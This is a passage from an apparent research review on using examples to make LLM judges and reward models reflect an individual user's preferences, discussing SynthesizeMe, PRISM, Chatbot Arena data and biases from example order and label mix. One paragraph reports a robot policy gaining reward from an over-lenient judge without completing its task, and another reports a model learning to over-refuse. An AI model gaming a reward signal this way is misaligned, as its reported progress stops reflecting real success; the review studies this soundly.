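A verdict counted as wrong if it included any incorrect outcome. The judge scored 0.61 on average. When the prompt did not state an objective, it scored 0.19, about the same as guessing. The agents scored higher, at 0.88, because an agent had to find only one good outcome, while the judge had to avoid every bad one. When the researchers asked for definitions, the judge got three right and Rawlsian fairness only partly right.

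The most relevant result for atypical users came from scrambling the payoffs. In the usual version of the game of chicken, both players get 2 if they both choose the first action. In the scrambled version, that combination gives one player 3 and the other 1, and a different combination gives both players 2. The prompt still lists all four pairs of payoffs, so the task is no harder for somebody who reads them. Yet accuracy fell for most concepts, and the judge's lead over the prompt without an objective shrank from 48 points to 36. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the model had seen these games in training and associated each combination of actions with its usual payoffs.

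Other researchers have seen the same weakness on other tasks. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) describes tests in which models did better than chance on altered versions of familiar tasks, such as arithmetic in base 9, but clearly worse than on the normal versions. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, gave models questions that required combining stored knowledge with a premise that contradicted some of it. The models often ignored the premise and answered from stored knowledge. A judge with an atypical user similarly has to set aside part of its usual standard and keep the rest. However, these experiments concern facts and calculations, and models may adapt more easily to unusual tastes.

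### Rules that contradict or bypass a default

Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023) returned to the ultimatum game in *Social Contract AI*, using a newer model, GPT-4, and rules that clearly opposed its default tendency to propose fair splits. The invented users were either selfish, keeping everything, or altruistic, giving everything away. In each round, one copy of GPT-4 read a record of ten games and wrote a policy for making offers, which a second copy then followed. After one revision, the second copy's offers closely matched the users'. When 80% of the users were selfish and 20% altruistic, about 80% of the runs ended with a selfish policy.

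The experiment does not directly test a judge, because GPT-4 was proposing splits and based its decisions on a written policy derived from the examples. It does show that a model could infer a rule opposed to its default from a handful of cases. But the rules were about as easy to infer as such rules can be, since selfishness and altruism are familiar ideas and offers of 0% or 100% leave no cut-off to locate. The users were also copies of a language model that behaved identically every time, so the record contained no mistakes.

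Even so, the learned rule did not carry over well to new situations. When the assistant had learned from selfish users dividing dollars and then had to divide grams of medicine, its offers moved strongly towards altruism, the prior that Fränken and colleagues had arbitrarily given it. They saw similar effects when it learned from sums under 1,000 and then had to divide two billion. The earlier games did not show whether the rule applied elsewhere, so the model relied on its prior. A user can reduce this risk by including examples from each kind of situation where they expect to use the judge.

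In *PREDICT*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024) chose preferences that a model should not be biased for or against. Their users move around a five-by-five grid and collect objects. Each user likes one shape and one colour, dislikes another shape and another colour, and doesn't care about the rest. GPT-4o had to infer these preferences from up to five examples per user and write them down. A separate program then collected objects based on the written preferences.

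Before asking for a description, the system attempts the task with its current guess about what the user wants. If the result differs from what the user did, GPT-4o revises the guess to explain the difference, up to three times per example. The system then checks each inferred taste against several examples and drops those with too little support, because users sometimes pick up an object they don't care about when it is on their way. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report an improvement of 66.2% over behavioural cloning, which copies the user's actions without inferring reasons for them. Like choosing diagnostic examples, the comparison step concentrates on cases where the current guess fails. An atypical taste may still be harder to infer than an arbitrary one, because it contradicts the model's expectations rather than filling a gap in them.

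The rules in all these experiments are simple, and a real user's rule may have exceptions. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) tested rules that combine several conditions. It found that models learned them from examples much as people do, and that both learned some kinds of rule less well than others. A model that can learn a single cut-off from examples therefore may not learn a rule with exceptions.

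Invented users also make it possible to test the limit that Sun and colleagues proved for a one-layer network. They generated artificial users, trained two networks to predict choices from earlier choices, and then tested them on users unlike any in training:

| Network and information | Users like those in training | Users unlike those in training |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, choices only | 93.6% | 78.3% |
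| GPT-2, choices only | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| One layer, with response times | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2, with response times | 90.5% | 87.5% |

The larger network, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, lost even more accuracy on unfamiliar users than the one-layer network did. This suggests that size alone doesn't solve the problem, although both networks learned only from this narrow set of artificial users, whereas a modern judge has read about a wide variety of people. Adding response times nearly closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar users and only slightly reduced accuracy on familiar ones. However, the simulated times followed the method's underlying theory exactly, and real people's times may not.

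A judge can also give a wrong verdict for reasons unrelated to the user's rule. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), the judge compared two paths through a grid, and the prompt stated which square was the goal. Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters did poorly, mainly because they miscounted visits to the goal. GPT-4.1 got all 100 pairs right, and a sample reply included a few lines of Python to do the counting. Examples of what the user wants can't fix errors like miscounting, but testing the judge with the full rule in the prompt, before hiding the rule, would show whether the judge can apply it.

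### What agents learn from wrong verdicts

Because an agent repeats whatever earns a reward, it can end up spending most of its time on cases the judge gets wrong. When Kwon and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with the much smaller GPT-2, labelling accuracy fell by 15% on average, but agent accuracy fell by 49%.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts video, to judge whether a simulated robot had completed its task. On a nut-assembly task, the judge often approved too early, and the robot collected more and more reward during training without ever succeeding.

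Their remedy uses examples, but only before training starts. A person or a script demonstrates the task a few times, and the researchers cut the recordings into clips that end at different moments, labelled as finished or unfinished. A second model proposes new wordings of the instruction, and the system keeps a new wording if it improves this score:

score = share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips approved

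The weight is small because a wrongful approval does much more harm than a missed success. It also means that a judge that rejects everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so the researchers ran the search ten times from different starting points and kept the best result. On a task of picking up and placing a can, the judge approved all the finished clips with the original instruction, but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones. With the new instruction, it approved 68.8% of the finished clips and none of the unfinished ones, and robots trained on its verdicts succeeded more often.

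Gumbsch and colleagues also compared their method with a judge that keeps a demonstration in its prompt and estimates how much of the task is complete. Robots trained by that judge solved some tasks but did substantially worse than those trained with the authors' method. The two judges also differed in model size and in the kind of score they gave, so the demonstration may not have caused the difference. Anybody would recognise the goals in these tasks, so the results are more informative about the judges' precision than about how they handle unusual wishes.

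Other work on training agents with stated objectives uses no examples. *Beyond Human Preferences* (2024) states the user's constraints in the prompt and asks the judge which of two attempts is better. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) invents users with some unusual wishes, such as one who answers only multiple-choice questions and one who speaks only Italian, but gives each wish a written criterion for the reward. These users would suit a test of showing the judge examples, because the criterion supplies the correct verdict for any new case.

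For an atypical user, the pattern of a judge's errors may matter more than their number. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained to answer factual questions or decline. When a judge wrongly rewarded a single answer, the model memorised that answer and nothing else changed. But one judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the model trained on its verdicts refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind. The problem was not visible in the model's overall accuracy or refusal rate.

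A judge that still uses its default criteria makes this kind of error, because all its mistakes are on outcomes where the user's judgment differs from the default. The user should therefore check its verdicts on those outcomes separately before training starts.

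## Predicting real users' choices from their earlier choices

A real person's rule is usually unknown, sometimes even to that person, so researchers can only check a judge's verdicts against the person's choices. Some chatbot services collect such choices by showing a user two answers to the same question and asking which is better. To test a judge, a researcher puts some of one user's choices in the prompt as labelled examples and has the judge predict the rest. If the examples help, the judge's pairwise accuracy should be higher with them than without them.

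### The records

Most of the data comes from two public datasets, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask whatever they like, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its dataset has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, or about 2.5 each. PRISM recruited about 1,500 people from 75 countries and focused on values and controversial subjects. Each person had five or six conversations and rated several answers from 1 to 100.

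In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) combined the two collections into a test set called PersonalRewardBench. They turned PRISM's ratings into pairs of answers, leaving out pairs rated less than 10% apart, and filtered both collections in three steps.

| What remained after each step | Arena pairs (users) | PRISM pairs (users) |
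|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| Users with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Pairs on which reasonable people could disagree | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Pairs on which five judges did not all agree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

In the second step, GPT-4o-mini did the sorting and matched the researchers' manual labels 83% of the time. In the third step, five models judged every pair in both orders.

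Because the last step keeps only pairs that judges disagree on, the default verdict should be right only slightly more often than chance, which means d is close to one half for almost every user. A user with ordinary tastes will disagree with the default on these pairs nearly as often as a user with unusual tastes, so a low default score here is not evidence that the users are atypical.

The same step may also have removed the most unusual choices. Ryan and colleagues call the discarded pairs "too obvious or adversarial" and wanted to exclude users who had picked a nonsensical answer by accident or on purpose. But a user could have sincerely preferred an answer that all five judges rejected.

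For each user, the oldest half of the choices can serve as examples, the next 20% can be used to check which examples work, and the newest 30% can be used for testing. *EpiPersona* uses the same split and reports 284 test pairs for Arena and 3,033 for PRISM. With 89 and 378 test users, that is about three pairs per person on Arena and eight on PRISM. These are too few to show whether examples worked for any one person, so the results are averages over many people.

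### How SynthesizeMe builds a prompt

A list of choices doesn't include the reasons for them. SynthesizeMe, the method that Ryan and colleagues tested on these records, has the model guess the reasons and keeps the guesses that prove useful:

1. The judge reads one of the user's earlier pairs without the label, guesses which answer the user chose and writes down a reason. If the guess is wrong, the program discards it. The program tries ten random selections of the user's pairs and keeps the selection that best predicts the choices set aside for checking.
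2. A model reads the surviving choices and reasons and writes a persona, a short description of the user.
3. The program repeats the first step with the persona in the prompt, again ten times, to select the examples for the final prompt.

The final prompt contains the persona and the selected examples, most with a reason attached. These reasons are explanations in the sense used earlier, except that the model wrote them and the user never saw them.

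This procedure has a serious weakness for atypical users. In step 1, the prompt contains nothing about the user, so the judge's guess is its default verdict. The program then keeps the pairs where that verdict matches the user's choice, and none of those pairs is diagnostic. Diagnostic examples can still get in later, because the program can add up to four examples without reasons, and the persona may change some of the judge's guesses in step 3. But the persona is based mainly on choices that the judge could have predicted anyway.

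The check on held-out choices is also weak for most Arena users. The median user has seven pairs in total, so the 20% held out is only one or two pairs. Picking the best of ten selections with so few pairs is close to picking at random.

### Examples against personas

The next table gives pairwise accuracy for the largest judge, Llama 3.3 70B, with 95% intervals.

| Information about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
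|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 56.7% ± 4.1 | 54.4% ± 1.2 |
| Selected examples | 62.0% ± 4.0 | 57.8% ± 1.3 |
| Persona | 53.7% ± 4.1 | 53.8% ± 1.3 |
| Persona and selected examples | 62.0% ± 4.0 | 57.0% ± 1.3 |

On PRISM, examples add 3.4 points, and the intervals don't overlap. The gain on Arena is larger, at 5.3 points, but it amounts to only about 15 of the 284 test pairs, and the intervals overlap. The Arena intervals are probably also too narrow. The scores and interval widths both fit 568 separate judgments, two per pair, which suggests that the model judged each pair in both orders and that the calculation treated the two verdicts as independent.

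(The abstract reports a gain of 4.4 points on Arena. That figure matches the lead over another baseline, a prompt containing a list of remembered facts about the user.)

Using the persona alone worked slightly worse than using no information about the user. One reason may be that the personas are vague. A sample persona in the paper describes "a thoughtful and empathetic individual who values nuance and balance in discussions", which would fit many people. Ryan and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini compare each PRISM persona with what the user had said they wanted from a chatbot. It found a strong match for 56.1% of the personas that the 70B model wrote. When the researchers paired personas with random users, it still found a match for 46 to 47%.

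Ryan and colleagues' method does best with examples in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. In the other two, which use the smallest judge, Llama 3.2 3B, the best versions with and without examples tie on Arena at 54.75%, and the version without examples scores higher on PRISM, 52.21% to 52.09%. Ryan and colleagues conclude that examples are crucial, on the grounds that the best version includes them in all six combinations.

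The 3B judge gained nothing from examples alone either. On Arena, it scored 53.2% with them and 54.2% by default, and on PRISM it scored 51.7% both ways. The 8B judge gained 1.4 points on Arena and 2.1 on PRISM. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that larger models learn more from labels.

Ryan and colleagues ran the full method on seven models from other families, and it beat the default in 12 of 14 comparisons. Both exceptions were on Arena, where Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.3% to 66.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 68.1% to 66.4%. These were single runs, so the losses could be chance. Ryan and colleagues suspect that Google had tuned these models on the public Arena data, which would make the default unusually good. On PRISM, the same two models gained 1.7 and 1.3 points.

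Examples of a user's earlier choices can help even a strong model. *P-GenRM* reports that SynthesizeMe raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 from 64.5% to 67.7% on Arena and from 56.3% to 58.5% on PRISM. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro with no information about the user did better on Arena than Llama 3.3 70B did with that user's examples, so it may be better to try a stronger model before improving the prompt.

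### What other people's choices can predict

Ryan and colleagues also trained a conventional reward model, a version of the same 70B Llama that outputs a numerical score for each answer. They trained it on tens of thousands of choices by all users, and its input did not identify the user whose choice it was predicting. Its accuracy was 71.5% on Arena and 63.5% on PRISM, well above that of the judge with the user's own examples. Adding each user's persona and examples to the reward model's input made almost no difference (72.2% and 63.4%).

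If a model with no information about the individual can reach 71.5%, many of the default judge's mistakes must concern things users generally agree on. The earlier gains from adding a few examples might therefore come partly from showing the judge what Arena users in general like. A researcher could test this by putting a different user's examples in the prompt and seeing whether the gain disappears.

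P-GenRM includes something close to that control, though for a model trained to read users' histories. The model scored 72.7% on Arena and 65.3% on PRISM with the user's own history, compared with 66.9% and 57.7% with the histories of the eight most similar users. At least for that model, the user's own choices therefore contained information that even the most similar users' choices did not.

The reward model also needs a lot of data. EpiPersona trained a similar one based on the 8B Llama and got only 54.1% on Arena and 57.1% on PRISM, compared with 68.3% and 64.3% for Ryan and colleagues' 8B version. EpiPersona probably scored lower because it trained on the much smaller filtered set. This approach is practical for a company with thousands of users, but not for one person setting up their own judge.

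### How many choices it takes

Ryan and colleagues tested how accuracy depends on the number of choices by giving the 70B judge between 2 and 15 pairs per Arena user. Accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each additional pair, and five pairs were enough to beat the default.

The curve is flawed, however, because the researchers measured accuracy at N pairs using only people with at least N pairs, so the group shrinks and changes as N rises. The users who remain at 15 pairs are the site's heaviest users, and they may be easier to predict for reasons other than the number of examples, perhaps because they know better what they want or ask similar questions every time. A fairer test would take only the users with 15 pairs and show the judge 2, 5, 10 and then all 15 of them.

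Accuracy on PRISM did not rise in the same way with the number of pairs. Ryan and colleagues attribute this to PRISM's limit of five or six conversations per person. A participant with many pairs has mostly rated several answers on the same few subjects, so the additional pairs repeat much of the same information. The diminishing returns in Bigelow and colleagues' formula would have the same effect. Ten choices about different subjects are probably more useful as examples than ten about the same subject.

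P-GenRM found that accuracy rose much faster with added pairs and levelled off sooner. On Arena, it was 59.8% with one pair, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. These figures are for a model trained on other users with the same number of pairs, so they may be a poor guide to how many examples an ordinary prompted judge needs.

### Plain examples and retrieved ones

The examples in SynthesizeMe are selected and come with reasons, unlike old choices that a user simply pastes in. P-GenRM tested a plain list of past choices with Llama 3.1 70B, and accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.7% on Arena and from 54.0% to 57.1% on PRISM. Only the PRISM gain is convincing, because the standard errors are about 2 points on Arena and 0.8 on PRISM.

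Another way to choose examples is to look for relevant ones. If the new question is about cooking, the user's earlier choices about recipes are probably more informative than those about politics. A retrieval system does this automatically by measuring how similar each past conversation is to the new one and placing the closest matches in the prompt. EpiPersona tried the idea with one, three and five retrieved examples, using Llama 3.3 70B as the judge:

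| Retrieved examples | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 64.2% | 55.9% |
| 1 | 59.3% | 55.8% |
| 3 | 63.1% | 56.4% |
| 5 | 64.1% | 56.2% |

The intervals are about ±4 points for Arena and ±1.2 for PRISM, so none of the small gains is distinguishable from zero. A single example seems to have lowered accuracy on Arena, where GPT-OSS-120B, the other judge in the test, lost a similar amount (from 64.4% to 59.7%). The judge may have given too much weight to one choice. Adding more examples reversed the loss but gave no benefit over using none.

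These results are hard to reconcile with those of Ryan and colleagues, and the difference in default scores helps explain why. Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.7% by default on Arena in their study and 64.2% in EpiPersona. Both studies use the same data split, so the gap probably comes from the prompt or other details of the setup. Ryan and colleagues' default prompt encourages the judge to speculate about the user even when it has no information about them, and bad guesses could easily mislead it. If that happened, part of the 5.3-point gain came from replacing those guesses, and a judge that never made them would have less to gain.

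EpiPersona's run of SynthesizeMe supports this reading. Starting from the higher default, and with GPT-OSS-120B writing the persona, SynthesizeMe raised the Llama judge's accuracy on Arena only from 64.2% to 64.4%. On PRISM it still gained 1.8 points. Across the three studies, a user's earlier choices help most reliably on PRISM, usually by 2 to 4 points, while the Arena gains depend heavily on what the researchers count as the default.

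Relevance does matter in that predictions can get worse when the topic is unfamiliar. EpiPersona divided the test pairs by how closely the new conversation resembled the user's past ones. When the resemblance was low, SynthesizeMe and another method that infers personas from choices scored 14 to 18 points lower. Fränken and colleagues had already found the same weakness with invented users. A judge that predicts somebody's taste in recipes may therefore do little better than the default when the conversation is about politics.

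### Training a model to use a user's choices

The largest gains in 2026 came from training models to read a user's history. P-GenRM starts with an 8B Llama that scores 56.4% on Arena and 52.0% on PRISM by default. For each new question, the trained model reads the user's past choices, writes a persona and a weighted list of criteria, and scores both answers against them. The criteria change with the question because a user might want brevity in a request for music and nuance in an argument about free will.

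The model is trained in three stages. It first imitates worked evaluations by a stronger model. It then generates its own evaluations and is rewarded for picking the answer the user chose, with a smaller reward for covering the preferences the user had stated. The last stage adds increasingly difficult pairs. After all three stages, accuracy reaches 72.7% and 65.3%, which is 5.5 and 2.1 points higher than a conventional reward model of the same size.

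P-GenRM can also use similar users' histories. Accuracy was highest, at 75.9% and 68.1%, when it averaged 16 separate evaluations based on the user's own history with 8 based on similar users' histories. With 16 of each, accuracy fell to 72.6% and 64.6%, slightly worse than with no averaging. Relying on similar users seems risky for an atypical user, because even the closest matches may not be very similar.

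EpiPersona runs a similar risk: it could make an unusual user seem more ordinary than they are. It turns each past choice into a list of numbers and replaces that list with the closest entry in a shared codebook, even if no entry matches the user's taste. The codebook has 256 entries for PRISM and 64 for Arena. A trained model uses the chosen entries to write a description of what the user is likely to want in the new conversation, and an ordinary judge reads it. With the Llama judge, accuracy rose from 55.9% to 59.2% on PRISM and from 64.2% to 65.0% on Arena.

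Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, argue that models use the examples but make little use of the labels. They trained small reward models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, to score answers with four of a user's labelled pairs in the input. They then swapped the chosen and rejected labels in those pairs, which reversed the correct prediction, but the models changed only 14% of the predictions they had originally got right. On one dataset, the Qwen model reached 97% accuracy in training but 53% on new pairs, apparently because it had memorised shortcuts, such as which questions tended to go with which answers. Adding an instruction to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help.

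Their alternative is to adjust the model's weights a little for each user, a technique called test-time training. After reading each pair, the model updates one of its weight matrices, W:

W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, v is a direction tied to higher scores, and η is the step size. A new answer then scores higher if it resembles the answers the user chose and lower if it resembles those they rejected. Swapping the labels swaps k⁺ and k⁻, which reverses the sign of every update, so the updates always depend on the labels. In the experiment, 78% of predictions changed after the swap. Accuracy on new pairs ranged from 61% to 75%, compared with 51% to 60% for the models that had the examples in their input.

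The users in this study were simulated. The simplest dataset had two, one who always preferred the more helpful answer and one who preferred the more honest answer. The models were also tiny by current standards and were trained to output a score. The 14% figure is therefore a poor guide to how a large prompted judge would behave, especially since text-davinci-002 could follow flipped labels years ago.

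### What the records leave out

People don't always choose consistently. They misread, get bored, or click on one of two answers they like equally. Let e be the chance that a recorded choice goes against the user's settled preference, and a the share of pairs on which the judge gets that preference right. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the judge's measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

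If e were 20%, a perfect judge would score 80%, and a judge that was right about 70% of preferences would score 62%, which is what Llama 3.3 70B scored with examples on Arena. Its default score of 56.7% would correspond to being right about 61% of preferences, so the real gain would be almost 9 points instead of 5. This correction requires knowing e, and the only way to measure e is to show people the same pair twice. Until someone does, a score in the low sixties could mean that the judge understands users badly or that users are hard to predict.

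The records also lack the user's reasons. Someone who picks a short, funny answer over a long, serious one may have wanted brevity or humour, and if the answers they chose elsewhere were also both shorter and funnier, the examples don't show which. PRISM partly makes up for this, because participants also described what they wanted. When P-GenRM added these descriptions to o3's prompt on a sample of PRISM pairs, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 64.2%. Adding an inferred persona and the user's own ratings of what mattered to them brought it to 66.2%.

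The biggest gap in the evidence on atypical users is that these results are almost never broken down by how unusual a person is. This is partly because Arena and PRISM users wrote their own questions, so usually nobody else judged the same pair of answers and there is no majority for a user to disagree with. He et al. avoid this problem by using items that several people labelled. Their judge first predicts whether a person has any preference between the two answers. If so, it then predicts which one they prefer, using only examples where that person took a side.

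Researchers could group Arena or PRISM users by how often the default verdict contradicts their earlier choices, then report the gain from examples for each group. Of these studies, P-GenRM comes closest to such a breakdown. It groups PRISM data by inferred preferences into clusters of 18 to 930 cases. Its accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 75.1% across clusters. The average, weighting each cluster equally, was 65.2%, almost the same as the overall accuracy of 65.3%.

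The conventional 70B reward model, which has no information about the individual, dropped from 63.4% overall to 60.6% by the same measure. This suggests that people in the small clusters differ somewhat from the majority and that a model trained to use their choices can compensate for the difference. But a small cluster can also include people with ordinary tastes and an uncommon subject. The clusters also depend on the model's inferences about each user, so anyone with strange tastes whom it wrongly classified as typical would be in a large cluster.

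## Experiments that change the number, order and labels of the examples

Records of real users' choices can show that a judge does better with examples, but not which property of the examples is responsible, because users' histories differ in length, order and mix of labels all at once. A controlled experiment changes one of these properties at a time and keeps the outcomes being judged the same. Most such experiments compare the judge's verdicts with those of a group of people or with its own earlier verdicts, so they are better evidence of how the prompt affects a judge's verdicts than of how well the judge serves a particular user.

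### More examples make verdicts steadier

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether adding examples to a judge's prompt reduces position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. GPT-3.5 answered each opening question in MT-Bench twice, and a judge compared the two answers in both orders. The judge counted as consistent if it gave the same verdict both times. The researchers then added three examples to the prompt: one in which the first answer was better, one in which the second was better, and a tie.

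| Judge | Consistent: no examples → three | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% → 77.5% | 30.0% → 10.0% | 5.0% → 12.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% → 55.0% | 50.0% → 16.2% | 1.2% → 28.7% |
| Claude v1 | 23.8% → 63.7% | 75.0% → 21.2% | 0.0% → 11.2% |

All three judges became more consistent, although GPT-3.5 mostly switched from favouring the first answer to favouring the second. But Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often with examples as without. The longer prompt also cost four times as much, so they left the examples out of their other experiments.

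In this test, consistency can rise without agreement. Both answers in a pair came from the same model and were often hard to tell apart, so "tie" was a reasonable verdict in either order. An example of a tie may have encouraged the judges to declare more ties, which would make them more consistent but no better at recognising a good answer.

In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried far more examples. GPT-4o scored answers to school maths problems from 1 to 10. Without examples, two runs of the same judge gave different scores to nearly half of the answers. The researchers gave the judge as many as 128 examples, each with a problem, an answer, a score and a written reason. Consistency between runs rose with the number of examples, though they report no further gain at 256 or 512. Adding problems and answers without scores or reasons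 made almost no difference.

GPT-4o had written those scores and reasons in earlier runs without examples, so the prompt contained many samples of the judge's default verdicts and nothing from a user. Such examples could make the judge more consistent without making it more accurate for an atypical user. Suppose the judge scores an outcome anywhere from 6 to 8, depending on the run, and the user would give it a 2. The examples might bring every run to 7, which is still five points too high.

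Song and colleagues also tested whether the evaluations got better. The share of comparisons won by evaluations written with many examples rose, but GPT-4o decided which evaluation was better. Checking whether the scores separated right answers from wrong ones would have been more convincing, since the maths problems have known answers.

### Current judges gain little after five examples

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge could replace one human annotator. The study covered 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. For each item, the researchers drew three people's labels, replaced one with the judge's label, and compared agreement among the three labels before and after the swap. The judge passed if the swap increased disagreement by no more than about 10%, allowing for sampling error.

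Judges passed in 35.3% of the 201 combinations of judge and dataset with five examples in the prompt, and in 37.3% with none. The change varied by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 65% of its datasets without examples and 80% with them, while GPT-5.6 Luna went from 41% to 29%.

On five of the datasets, Omar and colleagues varied the number of randomly chosen examples from zero to fifteen. In most cases little changed after three to five examples, and only four pass-or-fail results changed after five. Results were more sensitive to the number of examples on a dataset about irony, and two Gemini models kept improving up to fifteen on one about the quality of synthetic speech. Among Chatbot Arena users, accuracy also kept rising up to fifteen pairs, but the users who had that many may have been easier to predict. Even where results levelled off at five, later examples might still help an atypical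 user, because the next ten random examples may have included few diagnostic ones.

The detailed results are more informative than the pass rates. The table below gives the agreement within a panel of two people and one judge, corrected for chance much like Cohen's kappa. *Loneliness* and *MultiPref* are two of the text datasets. In MultiPref, people chose between chatbot answers.

| Judge | Loneliness: no examples → five | MultiPref: no examples → five |
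|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.57 → 0.69 | 0.33 → 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.56 → 0.65 | 0.32 → 0.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.32 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.41 → 0.61 | 0.24 → 0.24 |
| Three people, no judge | 0.90 | 0.28 |

On Loneliness, examples helped all eleven text judges, though none improved enough to pass. On MultiPref, eight of the eleven did slightly worse with examples. One explanation is that the people who labelled Loneliness shared a clear standard that the judges didn't have by default. This resembles an atypical preference, because the labels are consistent and many contradict the default verdict. The people who labelled MultiPref often disagreed with each other, so five of their labels may reflect different standards. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two datasets also differ in other ways. If it is right, examples may help a judge with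 an atypical user, whose labels all come from one person and may be consistent even where a group's are not.

*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) reports an earlier result that fits the same pattern. Its prompts included one example per label, chosen from cases on which human evaluators agreed. The examples barely improved agreement with people on most tasks, but when Claude 3 Sonnet rated the fluency of summaries, agreement rose from 4.5% to 35.57%. Without examples, the model's fluency ratings almost always differed from people's, so nearly any example would show it how their judgments differed.

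### The order of the examples

In the ultimatum-game prompt at the start, the three labels appear in the order Yes, No, No. Reordering the examples to No, No, Yes would leave the evidence about the user unchanged, but a model that favours the last label it reads would lean towards No with the first order and Yes with the second. Zhao and colleagues identified this recency bias in GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), along with majority-label bias, a tendency to favour the most frequent label among the examples. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that Zhao and colleagues also traced some bias to the model itself, which favours words that were common in its training text. Lu and colleagues found in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2022) that reordering the same examples could change accuracy by up to 30 points.

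Typical order effects seem smaller in newer models. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5, and 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The tasks included sorting news articles by topic and solving maths problems. For each task, they drew ten sets of 8 to 28 examples and tried each set in ten orders. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.97 points across orders and 2.25 across sets, so reordering the examples mattered almost as much as replacing them. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of ten orders would beat the worst by about 6 points.

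Accuracy usually varied less with larger models. In the Qwen2.5 family, the standard deviation across orders of the examples fell from 2.2 points with 0.5 billion parameters to 1.2 points with 7 billion. GPT-5 nano did not fit that trend. Its accuracy varied by 2.3 points across orders and 2.0 points across sets of examples.

These figures may understate the risk to a user. The classification prompts averaged two examples per label and had far more variety than a yes/no prompt with three or four examples. Average accuracy also doesn't show how many individual verdicts change. If one order makes the judge wrongly accept ten outcomes and another makes it wrongly reject ten different ones, twenty verdicts have changed but accuracy is the same.

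Other recent work suggests that order still affects current models. *SMMILE* (2025) tested nine open models on medical questions with images, using 69 problems in which at least one example had the same answer as the question. It reports recency bias, based on comparing results when such an example came last with results when it came earlier. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) found much larger effects when models had to process many items at once. Every model had a gap of at least 40 points between its best and worst order, and Llama 4 Maverick's was around 90. Accuracy was usually highest when items with the majority label came first. However, those items were the material to process, not labelled examples in a prompt, so the effect may differ in size for examples.

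Few studies have measured these effects directly on judges. Song and colleagues remark that prompts with examples are sensitive to order, but they don't measure how much. A user can measure this for their own judge by reversing the order of the examples, having it judge the same outcomes again and counting the verdicts that change.

The order of the examples can also be informative. If a user's taste has changed, their latest choices are better evidence than their earliest ones. Putting the newest examples last would then make recency bias helpful, unless the bias is so strong that the last example outweighs all the others.

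### The mix of labels

Majority-label bias persists in newer models. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open language models, describes a test that used four examples labelled as positive or negative in sentiment, in every unbalanced mix of the two labels. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions relied less on the majority label. *BiasICL* (2025) tested models that read medical images. When the researchers raised the share of examples with a positive label and kept the total number constant, the models gave positive diagnoses more often, almost in proportion.

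*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested the effect on a yes/no judge. A video model answers questions about short clips, and the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, decides whether each answer matches a reference answer. The judge reads only text, not the clips. Its verdict is "Yes" or "No", whichever it gives the higher probability.

The judge's prompt had four examples, each with a Yes or No verdict. One set of examples had one Yes, two sets had two, and one set had three. In every condition, the judge saw the same answers to 200 questions from each of two datasets, so only the examples could change its verdicts. Two people labelled the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed on 85% and 86% of the answers, and another model, Claude Opus 4.7, settled the rest.

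| Dataset | Yes labels in the prompt | Judge accepts | People accept | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 | 0.36 |
| NExT-QA | 2 of 4 | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 | 0.17 |
| NExT-QA | 2 of 4 | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 | 0.30 |
| NExT-QA | 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 | 0.19 |
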